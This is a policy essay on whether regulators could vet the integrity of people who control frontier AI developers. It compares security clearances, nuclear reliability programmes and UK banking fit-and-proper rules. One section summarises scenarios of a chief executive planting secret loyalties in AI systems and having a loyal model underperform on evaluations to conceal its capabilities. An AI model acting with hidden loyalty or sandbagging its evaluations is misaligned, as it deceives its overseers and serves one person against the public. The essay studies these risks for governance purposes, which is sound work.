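# How regulators could vet the integrity of people who control frontier AI systems

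## What integrity vetting is and why it is proposed for AI leaders

Integrity vetting is an official inquiry into whether a person is honest and reliable enough to hold a position of power. Governments have long vetted people who handle state secrets, nuclear material or other people's money. A British bank normally needs its regulators' approval before a new chief executive takes over. For an American defence contractor to do classified work, its most senior manager must hold a security clearance, which is government permission to access classified information. The people who run frontier AI developers (companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability) do not appear to need any such approval. Some may hold clearances because their companies have contracts for classified work, but building the models does not itself require one.

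In AI policy, "vetting" often means testing models rather than checking the people who control them. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) proposes mandatory testing of frontier models before release, much as the US government checks cars and medicines. Laws and other frameworks have a similar focus. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine frameworks, from US state bills to the EU's code of practice, and found that all of them include duties to write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar duties in the statutes of California, New York and Illinois, along with incident reporting. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) deals with testing before public release, and a House bill covered in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of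 Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

New York comes closest to requiring AI developers to disclose who controls them. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the state's General Business Law, will bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement of ownership. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the past five years; for a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, would require the same list at the federal level and raise the fine for not filing from $1,000 a day to $10,000. Neither provision attaches any consequence to who the owners are, so an owner with a fraud conviction would be listed like any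 other. A list of owners also differs from a list of controllers, meaning people who can direct a company through shares, votes or appointment rights, whatever their job title.

The FRONTIER Act would scrutinize the people who assess AI developers more closely than the people who lead them. It would license outside assessors and require them to audit their own personnel and leadership for independence from the AI industry. A yearly audit of each developer would check whether the company has designated senior people to carry out its safety framework and given them enough power to do it. The audit would not cover whether those people are trustworthy, and the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which goes through the whole bill, describes no vetting of individuals.

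New York may already have an agency that could vet AI leaders. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the state's new AI office is part of its Department of Financial Services. The department already judges whether people are fit to run financial firms, but nobody has told it to do the same for AI.

### What integrity is, and what it isn't

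In vetting, integrity means a settled habit of telling the truth to people entitled to it, keeping promises, and using the powers of an office for the purposes that justify the office. A person with integrity does these things even when they would gain from a lapse and nobody would notice.

Real vetting systems tend to assess other qualities alongside integrity, such as competence and loyalty to a state. A chief executive who truthfully reports that a safety test failed, but has no idea what to do next, lacks competence. Loyalty is also distinct from integrity, because a person's patriotism or nationality doesn't determine whether they are honest with regulators.

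The most worrying confusion is between integrity and agreement on policy, because a regulator who confuses them is running a political test. An executive who testifies against AI regulation and pays for campaigns against it has given no evidence about their integrity. Praising a safety rule in public while telling staff to evade it, however, is strong evidence of dishonesty.

In an invented case, a bank chooses a new finance director. The rules name that post, so the candidate is a covered person, meaning someone a vetting rule applies to because of their office, ownership or access. The form asks whether she has ever left a job during an investigation into her conduct, and she ticks "no". Officials write to her former employers, and one replies that she resigned nine years ago, a week after it opened an inquiry into her expense claims. She says nobody told her about any inquiry, but the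 employer produces an email inviting her to an interview.

The standard of proof is how probable an allegation must be before a decision-maker treats it as fact. If the standard is "more likely than not", the officials may well conclude that she read the email. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In licensing it often falls on the applicant, so a tie would have gone against her. The officials then make a whole-person assessment, weighing all the favourable and unfavourable information together, with no single fact automatically disqualifying her. The expense claims were small, and nine clean years outweigh them. But the officials refuse her application because she gave the false answer only a month ago, to the people who would have to rely on her word.

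(Had they approved her, she might have gone on to continuous vetting, the automated and reported checks that carry on after approval.)

But suppose the email went to an account she had stopped using. Then she is a false positive, a trustworthy person whom the process flags as a risk. The proportion of refused people who are false positives depends heavily on the base rate, the share of a group who will commit the misconduct in question. If the base rate is very low, most of the people refused can be trustworthy even when officials are careful.

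### Spies, deceivers and usurpers

People who want vetting for AI leaders may want quite different things from it, and existing systems do not serve all of them.

One aim of integrity vetting is to stop spies and thieves. A model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, are worth stealing, and insiders are well placed to steal them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks developers to guard against threats from inside the company as well as outside, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests tiered access to the most advanced internal systems, potentially with security clearance. Governments created clearances to stop people from handing secrets to others, so investigators look at foreign contacts, debts and anything a blackmailer could use. Personnel reliability programmes, which are initial and continuing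 checks on people who handle nuclear weapons, nuclear material or dangerous pathogens, also guard against theft and sabotage, but they look as well for people who are too ill, drunk or distressed to work safely.

Another aim is to stop reckless or deceptive management. Financial regulators do this with a fit and proper test, which assesses a person's honesty, competence and financial soundness, to keep out directors who would gamble with deposits or lie about the accounts. The counterpart in AI would be an executive who releases a model knowing that its safety evaluation went badly, or who tells the board that tests took place when they didn't. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, asserted that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments within two years. That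 is a reason to look harder at management, but it isn't yet evidence of bad character, since a company can abandon a commitment openly and for sincere reasons. A vetting officer would need to establish whether somebody concealed the change or never meant the promise.

The last aim is to stop a leader from using AI to take power, and no existing vetting system is a ready-made model for this. Security clearances come closest in seriousness, but the US president and members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, without a clearance investigation. Some of the people best placed to misuse state power are therefore not vetted this way. Proposals to screen leaders for malevolent traits such as psychopathy also serve this aim.

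The aim of a vetting regime matters because passing a check designed for one aim is weak evidence about the others. A security clearance means the government does not expect an executive to sell secrets, but that executive may still regularly mislead the board. Someone who intends to use AI to take over a country may have no foreign handler, gambling debts or history of accounting fraud, and so could pass checks that look for these.

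### The argument from takeover

The fullest statement of the concern about leaders is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. It notes that seizing power has always taken many people. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check. AI systems that outperform human experts could replace these people, which would remove that check. The paper argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to exploit this.

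The first of two main routes described for AI leaders is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. For example, a chief executive could replace human researchers with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the one it builds. Eventually an army buys a descendant, which behaves perfectly in every security test until the chief executive gives it an order. By the time military officials inspect the system, the loyalty may have been planted years earlier, inside a company.

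According to an April 2025 paper, inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing would be very difficult because it would take a great deal of technical work, but automating AI research removes the people who would notice. The paper ranks project leaders above foreign agents as a source of secret loyalties partly because a chief executive can replace the colleagues whom an outsider or a junior engineer would have to get past.

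The other route is exclusive access. Companies use their models internally for months before release, and they are likely to restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities further as these grow. Such restrictions may not bind a company's leader, who could demand unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability. A small group could then have abilities in hacking, weapons design and political strategy that nobody outside knew about, especially if they told a model loyal to them to do badly on its evaluations. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research raised a similar worry that power could build up undetected through a company's internal use of its own systems.

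This argument is about opportunity, and its cases are scenarios. According to the paper, every one of its risk factors requires AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and some of the routes also require governments and armies to hand important work to AI. But the argument does not depend on a single company being dominant, on AI escaping human control, or on the intentions of anyone now running a developer. Well-controlled AI makes some of the risks worse if the person in control is the problem.

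The paper proposes rules for how AI systems behave, audits for hidden loyalties and wider sharing of control, but it does not argue for vetting. Supporters of vetting have to add that if a job carries this much opportunity, the public has a stake in who gets it.

### Why not just regulate the models?

The basic objection to integrity vetting is that governments should regulate what companies and models do, not the character of the people in charge. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, described the key debate in frontier AI policy as a choice between regulating models and regulating their uses, which leaves out character. There is a good reason to leave it out, because a sound test for dangerous capabilities gives the same result whoever runs the company, and it still works after a trusted founder retires, changes their mind, or makes a mistake.

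Most people drafting proposals seem to favour overseeing models and companies rather than vetting the people who run them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each proposed a new oversight body, modelled respectively on the US aviation regulator, the international nuclear agency and FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. All three proposals centred on outside testing of models. Anthropic (2026) likewise proposed that developers, as companies, should have duties to test, bring in evaluators and disclose. Chief executives are unlikely to volunteer for an examination of their own honesty, so their agreement counts for little here. ARI's position is better evidence because it has no such stake, and its six minimum conditions for a federal law also concern measures such as standards, evaluations and audits.

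The objection is stronger when applied to takeover. Researchers at Forethought suspect that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. An opportunist's record would be clean until that chance arrived, so vetting would pass them. Government vetting also carries a risk. Heads of state are on the same list of likely coup leaders as AI executives, and a government that can approve or remove the head of an AI company gains influence over the company's AI.

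Supporters of vetting can answer that model rules depend on the honesty of the people who apply them. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would have large developers send the government a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. It would also give licensed assessors access to the unredacted records and staff of the very largest developers. These are serious powers, but the bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage from a model that helps with certain weapons, commits grave crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A model that secretly obeys its chief executive is not evading control, so much of the secret-loyalty scenario would fall outside the definition. And if the chief executive is the adversary, the company's own summary is unlikely to reveal it. Forethought concedes that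 a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends.

The rules for AI models are also, for now, weaker than the objection assumes. According to ARI, as of August 2026 no existing or proposed law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Until one does, safety depends a good deal on the choices of a few people.

A government could vet AI leaders and also regulate their models, just as it applies both fitness tests and capital rules to banks. Vetting can therefore be justified even if the rules on models work, but only if it adds something to them. Officials would have to identify the people who would abuse this kind of power, using records from before they held it, without rejecting too many honest people.

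## How security clearances and personnel reliability programmes decide

The US security clearance system is the obvious starting point for vetting AI leaders. It covers millions of people, many of whom work for private companies, and it has written rules for deciding, from the details of a person's life, whether to grant a clearance. Nuclear sites add stricter checks for people who could cause a disaster through a single lapse.

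### From sponsorship to investigation

A government agency, or a company with classified work, has to sponsor a candidate for a clearance, and the job has to need the access. The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally the SF-86, on which lying can be a crime. It covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drugs, arrests and some mental health history.

Investigators then compare the answers with police, court, credit and employment records. They also interview the candidate and, for the highest clearances, people such as neighbours and colleagues. Most investigators work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs the majority of federal background investigations. AI now speeds up some of this work. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency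 is trying to have AI make very small decisions and pass the results to a human.

### The thirteen guidelines

Investigators collect the evidence, and an adjudicator decides what it means. Adjudicators across the federal government apply the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), or Directive 4, issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent. The directive took effect on 8 June 2017 and was still the standard in mid-2026.

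Four of its thirteen guidelines concern divided loyalties: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. Five cover things that might impair a person's judgement or expose them to pressure: sexual behaviour, finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions. The other four are mostly about whether the person obeys rules and tells the truth: personal conduct, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information and the use of information technology.

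Every guideline explains the concern, lists facts that could disqualify someone, and then lists mitigating conditions, which are facts that could remove the concern. Unpaid debts count against a candidate, for example, but much less if they came from a divorce or a medical emergency and the candidate dealt with them responsibly. The passage of time is a mitigating condition under most of the guidelines if the behaviour is unlikely to happen again.

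The adjudicator then makes a whole-person assessment using nine factors, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, why they did it, and whether they have changed. A single serious problem can be enough for a refusal, as can several small ones that would not justify it individually.

Congress has made some exceptions to this weighing. No agency may clear a current user of illegal drugs, however good the rest of the file is. For some especially sensitive programmes, the law also rules out people who have served at least a year in prison for a crime, unless the agency grants a waiver and records its reasons.

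Lying to the investigators does not automatically bar a candidate, but refusing to give full and truthful answers will "normally" lead to an unfavourable decision, because the process depends on what candidates disclose about themselves. The officials who turned down the finance director in the earlier example reasoned in the same way.

Clearances differ from other kinds of licensing mostly in how they treat doubt. An adjudicator may approve a candidate only if doing so is "clearly consistent" with the national interest, and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. The candidate therefore bears a heavy burden of proof, and the adjudicator can refuse a clearance without finding that the candidate has done anything wrong.

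This rule makes sense if a wrong approval could expose a network of agents, while a wrong refusal means that somebody has to take a different job. It would be harder to defend for the founder of an AI company, who could lose control of the company over an unproven suspicion. Supporters of vetting could reply that a wrong approval might also do far more harm in AI. But that depends on how likely the takeover scenarios are, which is much less certain than the damage done by spies.

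Adjudicators can also approve someone with a warning or with conditions, such as extra monitoring, limits on access or regular financial statements. A candidate they refuse can usually ask for a review.

### An engineer's file

Suppose an AI developer wins a contract to test a model on classified data and sponsors one of its engineers, a US citizen, for a security clearance. His questionnaire lists $60,000 of debt and a brother who works for a state-owned bank in a country that often tries to recruit Americans as spies. It doesn't mention a written warning he received from his previous employer three years ago for copying its source code to his own laptop so he could work over a weekend.

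The adjudicator considers the engineer's brother under the heading of foreign influence, asking whether a foreign government could use him to put pressure on the engineer. It could, because the two talk every week. But the engineer has lived in the United States for twenty years and has a wife, children and a house there. Under the directive, ties like these can outweigh a foreign one if they are deep enough. The adjudicator decides that they reduce the concern but do not remove it.

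The debt is easier to judge because two mitigating conditions apply. It came from his wife's emergency surgery, and he has kept to a repayment plan for more than a year.

The copied code raises a concern under two guidelines, because protected information includes a company's proprietary information as well as government secrets, and the laptop was not an authorized device. But he did it once, to get his work done, and responded well to the training that followed, so the adjudicator treats this as mitigated too.

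The remaining issue is the written warning for misconduct at work that he left off the questionnaire, which asks about such warnings. A deliberate omission would be the most serious thing in the file, but he says he misread the question. If he noticed the mistake himself and wrote to the investigators a week later, before anyone raised it, a mitigating condition covers him. He would then probably get his clearance, perhaps on condition that he stays away from work concerning his brother's country.

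If he admitted to the warning only after an investigator produced a copy, he loses that mitigating condition. The adjudicator may still think he probably misread the question. A bank regulator using a "more likely than not" standard would then accept his explanation, but in a clearance decision the remaining doubt counts against him.

The engineer could lose his clearance because of his brother, even if he had never told a lie. Much of Directive 4 works this way, because it is about how much pressure a person might come under as well as how honest they are. For vetting an AI leader, the most useful parts would be the guidelines on personal conduct, criminal conduct and protected information, and the part of the financial guideline that covers embezzlement and expense fraud.

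The directive is less useful for screening out a leader who might misuse power. Its guideline on allegiance covers people who support or associate with attempts to overthrow the government, and its guideline on psychological conditions mentions manipulative and exploitative behaviour. An adjudicator could use either guideline against somebody who had already behaved in these ways, but not against an opportunist with a clean record.

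### Checks after approval

People with a secret clearance used to go ten years between reviews, and those with a top-secret clearance five, according to *All DOD personnel now receive continuous security vetting* (Vergun, 2021). A person's circumstances can change a lot in that time, and some notorious spies kept their clearances throughout. Insiders also adapt to the measures meant to stop them, which is why *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI systems that act as insiders, compares the field to an arms race.

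Continuous vetting has now largely replaced those reinvestigations. By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled all of its cleared personnel, about 3.6 million people, in continuous vetting. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) completed the change for defence contractors by ending their periodic reinvestigations. The guidance is dated 22 April, and DCSA (2026) announced the change on 19 May. Contractors' staff must instead submit a new questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. For people with a secret clearance, that is twice as often as they were previously reinvestigated.

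Between questionnaires, computers search criminal, financial and terrorism databases for new entries. If a search finds something, an adjudicator considers whether the person reported it voluntarily, told the truth about it and sought help. The adjudicator also considers whether to suspend the person's access in the meantime.

The system is still incomplete. Agencies do not yet recognize each other's enrolments, so DCSA may ask for a fresh questionnaire from someone another agency already monitors. *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026) notes a warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the computer system behind background investigations could face further delays.

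A bigger limitation for AI is that databases record only some kinds of misconduct. A computer can find a record of an arrest or a bankruptcy, but there is usually no record when a chief executive misleads the board about a safety test, unless someone sues or complains to a regulator. Continuous vetting of AI leaders would therefore need other sources, such as reports from colleagues.

### The nuclear model

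Nuclear programmes already use reports from colleagues. The Department of Energy applies Directive 4 to decide who may access classified matter and special nuclear material, such as plutonium. It adds the Human Reliability Program (Title 10, Code of Federal Regulations, Part 712) for the most dangerous jobs, such as working on nuclear explosives and guarding or moving large quantities of weapons-grade material.

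Under the rules in force in early 2025, a person needed a high-level clearance to be considered, and then had to qualify again every year. A supervisor reviewed their behaviour at work, a doctor examined them, and a psychologist interviewed them. Security officials went through their file again, and a manager looked at all the results together. The person also had to take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year.

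Everyone in the programme had to report worrying behaviour in themselves and others. Supervisors watched for signs such as deceit, uncontrolled anger, money trouble, repeated absence and broken safety rules. A supervisor who had reason to doubt someone's reliability had to take them off sensitive work at once, and officials investigated afterwards. This temporary removal did not count as a finding against the person and was not in itself a reason to cut their pay.

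Commercial nuclear power plants have a lighter version, in section 73.56 of the same title. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the rules, but the company that runs the plant decides who gets access. In early 2025 the company had to check the identity, employment, credit and criminal history of anyone who wanted to enter protected areas without an escort, and give them a psychological assessment. Once they were inside, the plant relied on behavioural observation, training staff to notice and report colleagues who were acting strangely. Workers had to report their own arrests. Supervisors reviewed each worker every year, and the company repeated the credit and criminal checks at least every five years.

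Personnel reliability programmes assess more than security clearances do, including whether someone is currently fit for duty. An honest, loyal technician who has barely slept since his father died may be unfit to handle a warhead this week but fit next month. Temporary removal suits that case well because it is quick and carries little stigma, and another technician can take his shift.

An AI company could copy this system of reports and temporary removal from duty for the engineers who handle its model weights. It would be much harder to use on a chief executive. Taking the head of a company off duty for a month would alarm investors and start a struggle over who is in charge, whatever the rules said about stigma. The reports would also have to come from people whose careers depend on the chief executive.

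### Proposals for AI companies

Several proposals would bring parts of these systems into AI companies, and the US government has begun to offer help. A national security memorandum from June 2026 gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* lists help with personnel vetting as one thing these partnerships should provide.

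Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make a fuller proposal in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda published in July by researchers from the AI security company Irregular, the research organization RAND and elsewhere. They want the government to adapt security clearances for people who handle model weights, training data and unpublished methods. The checks would cover finances, foreign contacts, criminal history, drug use and social media, and continue after hiring. All their reasons concern theft and infiltration. They cite North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

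The agenda lists background checks as the tenth most cost-effective way to improve AI security. To produce the ranking, the researchers interviewed five experts and drew up 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met at a workshop, added ideas and rated each project's importance. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts in each area. They combined these figures in a formula:

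cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The result is weak evidence for vetting. Background checks scored 0.48, while the top item, a library of security resources, scored 2.29. They ranked eleventh, but the table shows them tenth because it leaves out a higher-scoring project that was already on the agenda's list of the most important ones. The experts also disagreed more about background checks than about the average project.

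The scoring scale makes small differences look large. Experts rated importance from 1 to 5, but the researchers converted a 4 into 10 points and a 5 into 100. Even if all fourteen experts rated background checks, the item would have risen from eleventh place to seventh if one of them had changed a 4 to a 5. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that the groups were small.

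Four of the authors declare financial interests. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies, and two of those three own shares in it. Irregular helped design the study and could profit from several of its recommendations. The fourth author co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias with these interests in mind. Neither declaration lists background checks among the recommendations that might benefit the companies, so the conflict matters less here than for, say, the advice on security testing.

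In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) described two ways for the government to investigate AI companies' staff. The government could give full clearances to researchers in sensitive roles, even if they have no government contract, but only US citizens would be eligible. Or it could run selected checks, for example for links to foreign intelligence agencies, and pass the findings to the company, which would decide what to do. These checks could include foreign nationals, but DCSA would need new legal powers to carry them out.

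A simpler option is to screen names against security databases and tell the company only whether each person passed. Chemical plants once had to screen people against a terrorist watchlist, and the programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to the plants. This is evidence that screening can find people who are already on a list, but little evidence that it can find dishonest executives, who are not on one.

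Mitch and colleagues see costs in all of this. DCSA already has a backlog, vetting intrudes on people's privacy, and clearance rules could shut out the foreign researchers on whom American AI companies depend. (The work drew on gifts from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, and from other supporters. RAND says that its donors have no influence over its findings.)

The last of those drawbacks became a practical problem in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

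Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* responds that companies should vet people by their access and conduct, not their nationality. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, by one 2023 estimate, and China is competing to hire them. Under the article's proposal, most staff would need only basic checks. People who use unreleased models or test them for weapons-related abilities would face questions about their foreign contacts, such as regular travel or business ties. The few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would go through something like Directive 4, and then continuous vetting.

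This is fairer than a ban based on nationality, and probably more accurate, since citizens can sell secrets too. Nationality still matters, though, because export law requires licences for some work by foreign nationals and may exclude Chinese citizens from certain weapons-related tests. California law is another obstacle, because an employer that buys an investigative report on a candidate must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and let them ask for a copy. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive evidence and give the company only a recommendation, but the candidate might then never find out what the evidence was.

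A regulator could also check a company's vetting without vetting anyone itself. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers describe their vetting procedures in confidential reports to regulators, along with records of security violations and figures on how they manage insider risk. With reports from several developers, a regulator could see which developers were careless, though it would still be relying on what each company reported about itself.

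### Who supervises the leader

Clearances and reliability programmes determine who may have access to something dangerous under someone else's supervision. If a cleared technician turns out to be a thief, guards and colleagues are still watching. An AI leader, however, sets the supervision. A chief executive may be able to choose who reads the access logs, replace the head of security and approve exceptions to the rules, including for themselves.

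The proposals for AI companies don't solve this problem. By Just Security's reasoning, a chief executive who can order someone to switch off a model's safeguards belongs in the strictest tier. But under the article's proposal the company does the vetting, so the chief executive's staff would be judging their boss. The selected checks that Mitch and colleagues describe have the same weakness, because the company decides what to do with the findings. A board could act on the findings instead, unless the person being vetted is a controller who can replace the board.

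Refusing or revoking a clearance also restricts a chief executive less than an engineer, who would lose access to the secrets. A chief executive without a clearance cannot read classified documents, and the company may lose its classified contracts. But the models are not generally classified, so the chief executive could still decide how to train and use them.

Existing security standards have a similar gap. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures for protecting model weights with five sets of government and industry guidance. They found no detailed standard for some critical measures, including vetting investors and other people in positions of influence. The main concern behind that vetting was foreign influence, so a standard for it might have little to do with honesty.

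Directive 4 also exempts the president, members of Congress and federal judges appointed by the president. But voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, and Congress can impeach a president or a judge. The head of an AI developer answers to a board and shareholders, and sometimes controls both. A vetting system for AI leaders would therefore need a body outside the company that could refuse them the job and keep monitoring them if they got it.

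## How financial regulators decide who is fit and proper

British regulators can stop a bank from appointing its chosen chief executive, and they can later remove one who turns out to be dishonest. They do so under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which looks at how firms treat customers and markets, shares this work with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that looks at whether banks and insurers are financially safe.

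The regime grew out of a parliamentary inquiry into failures exposed by the financial crisis, according to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2025). The inquiry found that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to committee decisions. Senior managers, such as chief executives and heads of risk, therefore need a regulator's approval, and each is accountable for a defined area. Firms themselves certify less senior staff who could do serious harm, such as traders and financial advisers. Conduct rules, which begin with a duty to act with integrity, apply to nearly everyone except support staff such as cleaners and receptionists.

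### One appointment

If the head of operations at a medium-sized bank resigns without warning, a deputy can fill in, but nobody can hold the job permanently without the regulators' approval. The bank used to have 12 weeks to find a successor and get them approved. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), a policy statement that took effect on 24 April, gives the bank 12 weeks to submit an application and lets the deputy stay until the regulators decide. They have up to three months, so an unapproved person could run the bank's computer systems for almost half a year. The PRA now holds stand-ins to the senior managers' conduct rules during that time.

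Suppose a bank wants to hire the head of technology at a rival. It has to apply for regulatory approval on her behalf, and must first satisfy itself that she is fit and proper. The FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety* gives three main considerations: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness.

To judge honesty, the bank looks at convictions, civil judgments, dismissals, findings by other regulators, and whether the candidate has been open with officials in the past. A conviction does not rule anyone out by itself, because it may be old, minor or irrelevant to the job. The bank judges competence by training and experience. The check on financial soundness covers problems such as bankruptcy and unpaid court debts, but a person of modest means can pass. Money trouble matters in a bank because it gives people a motive to steal. This check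 would probably be of little use to an AI regulator assessing a founder worth billions.

The bank also needs a criminal record check that is no more than six months old (the limit was three months until April). The regulators have dropped this requirement for people who already hold an approved post in the same group. The PRA argued that this adds no risk because senior managers must disclose criminal proceedings anyway, but such disclosure depends on the honesty of the people the PRA is checking.

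The next step is to check references. Most British employers can limit a reference to dates and a job title, but financial firms have to answer a standard set of questions about anyone who worked for them in the past six years, including whether they disciplined the person for misconduct. If they later learn something that would have changed their answers, they have to send a correction. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) cut the time firms should take to answer a reference request from six weeks to four.

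Suppose the candidate resigned while her last employer was investigating whether she had hidden a system failure from its board. Firms had told the FCA that the standard questions might not bring out this kind of information. Under guidance that both regulators issued in April, the employer should now consider disclosing the unfinished investigation. To do so, it needs reasonable grounds to believe the misconduct happened, and it doesn't have to pass on anything it hasn't properly verified.

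Some firms objected that these disclosures could breach employment law or spread unproven allegations. Employers seem just as likely to disclose too little, since one that fears a lawsuit can decide that its grounds are too weak and leave out the investigation.

The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the new head of operations will answer for, such as technology, outside suppliers and recovery from cyberattacks. The PRA decides on this post but needs the FCA's consent. Officials compare the application with their own records and may interview her. If they do, they would certainly ask about the system failure. By law they can approve her only if they are satisfied that she is fit and proper, so the burden of proof is on her, as in a clearance decision. But the standard is lower than for a clearance, because she does not have to remove every doubt.

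The regulators can also approve someone for a limited time or with conditions, but HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains why they rarely do. To impose a condition, a regulator has to issue a formal warning notice and then a decision notice. These notices carry a stigma, and the bank or the candidate can challenge the decision at a tribunal. The government plans to let firms ask for a condition or time limit themselves. The regulator would then need to issue notices only if it refused the application or changed the terms.

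If a candidate gets the job, the bank must reassess her fitness at least once a year. Certified staff go through a similar review. *Fitness and Propriety* (2019), which is industry guidance, recommends extra assessments after events such as a disciplinary finding, and more frequent ones for people the firm already has concerns about.

The regulators can withdraw her approval if they later conclude that she is not fit and proper. They can also prohibit her from working in some or all of the financial industry, and breaking a prohibition is a crime.

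It is hard to tell how many unsuitable people this process stops. The regulators' headline figures measure only how quickly they approve or refuse applications. The PRA cut its median decision time from 62 days to 28 in a year, and the FCA decided 99.7% of applications within three months in its latest quarterly figures. Counting refusals would underestimate the number of people stopped, because a bank that expects a refusal can withdraw its application, and some people with bad records never apply.

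### Responsibility without prediction

The statement of responsibilities matters most when something goes wrong. Senior managers have a legal duty of responsibility for their own areas. To penalize a manager for breaching this duty, a regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible at the time for the part of the business where the breach happened, and that the manager did not take the steps to prevent it that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally meant to put the burden of proof on managers, who would have had to show that they had acted reasonably. It dropped the reversed burden in 2016, before it came into force.

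A conduct rule imposes a similar standard. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them had trouble using their accounts for weeks. Five years later the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for breaking the rule. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its main technology supplier properly, including checking that the supplier was ready for the move. The PRA did not have to show that he was dishonest, or that anyone should have foreseen the failure when he was appointed.

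The hardest part of vetting is guessing what a candidate will do in a job they have never held. A regulator enforcing a duty of responsibility avoids this because it examines a particular failure, for which there are emails, minutes and test results. The duty also gives honest but careless managers a reason to be careful, which a character check does not.

An AI developer could name one executive as responsible for testing models before release. If the company released a model without the promised tests, the regulator would ask what that executive knew and whether they had asked for the missing results or tried to delay the release. Having assumed that somebody else was handling it would no longer be much of a defence.

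However, a manager can be at fault under the duty of responsibility only if the company has broken a rule. If the law requires a developer to publish a safety framework but not to have a good one, an executive who publishes a bad one on time is not at fault. A fine also comes after the harm. The threat of a fine might well have made a bank's technology chief more careful, but it is unlikely to worry somebody who expects to control the government that would collect it. The duty is therefore much better suited to preventing reckless management than to preventing a takeover.

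Vetting may also make recruitment harder. Several firms told HM Treasury that Britain's rules on individual accountability put off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. AI developers compete for a small number of senior people, many of whom could work in another country.

### Has the regime changed behaviour?

The best-known evidence is a consultation that the regulators began in 2023, which received 140 responses. The PRA reported that 88% of respondents thought the regime made it easier to hold individuals to account, and 82% thought that individual accountability supported good conduct and the safety of firms. The lowest figure was for vetting, where 75% agreed that the fitness requirements helped firms to appoint qualified people.

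These are opinions, mostly from the industry the regime covers, and not measures of misconduct. A firm could be wrong in believing that its managers had become more careful. Even a clear fall in misconduct since 2016 would be hard to attribute to the regime, because the financial crisis also led to tougher capital rules, larger fines and closer supervision. The survey is reasonable evidence that people who work under the regime think it is worth having, but weak evidence that it keeps dishonest people out.

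After a decade of experience, HM Treasury has become more sceptical of parts of the regime, concluding that several of the legal requirements do not further improve governance or conduct. This conclusion rests heavily on what firms told the government, and they have an obvious interest in less paperwork. But some of the details are persuasive. Firms with many certified staff reported carrying out thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents thought the certificate had become a formality.

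### Fewer people to vet

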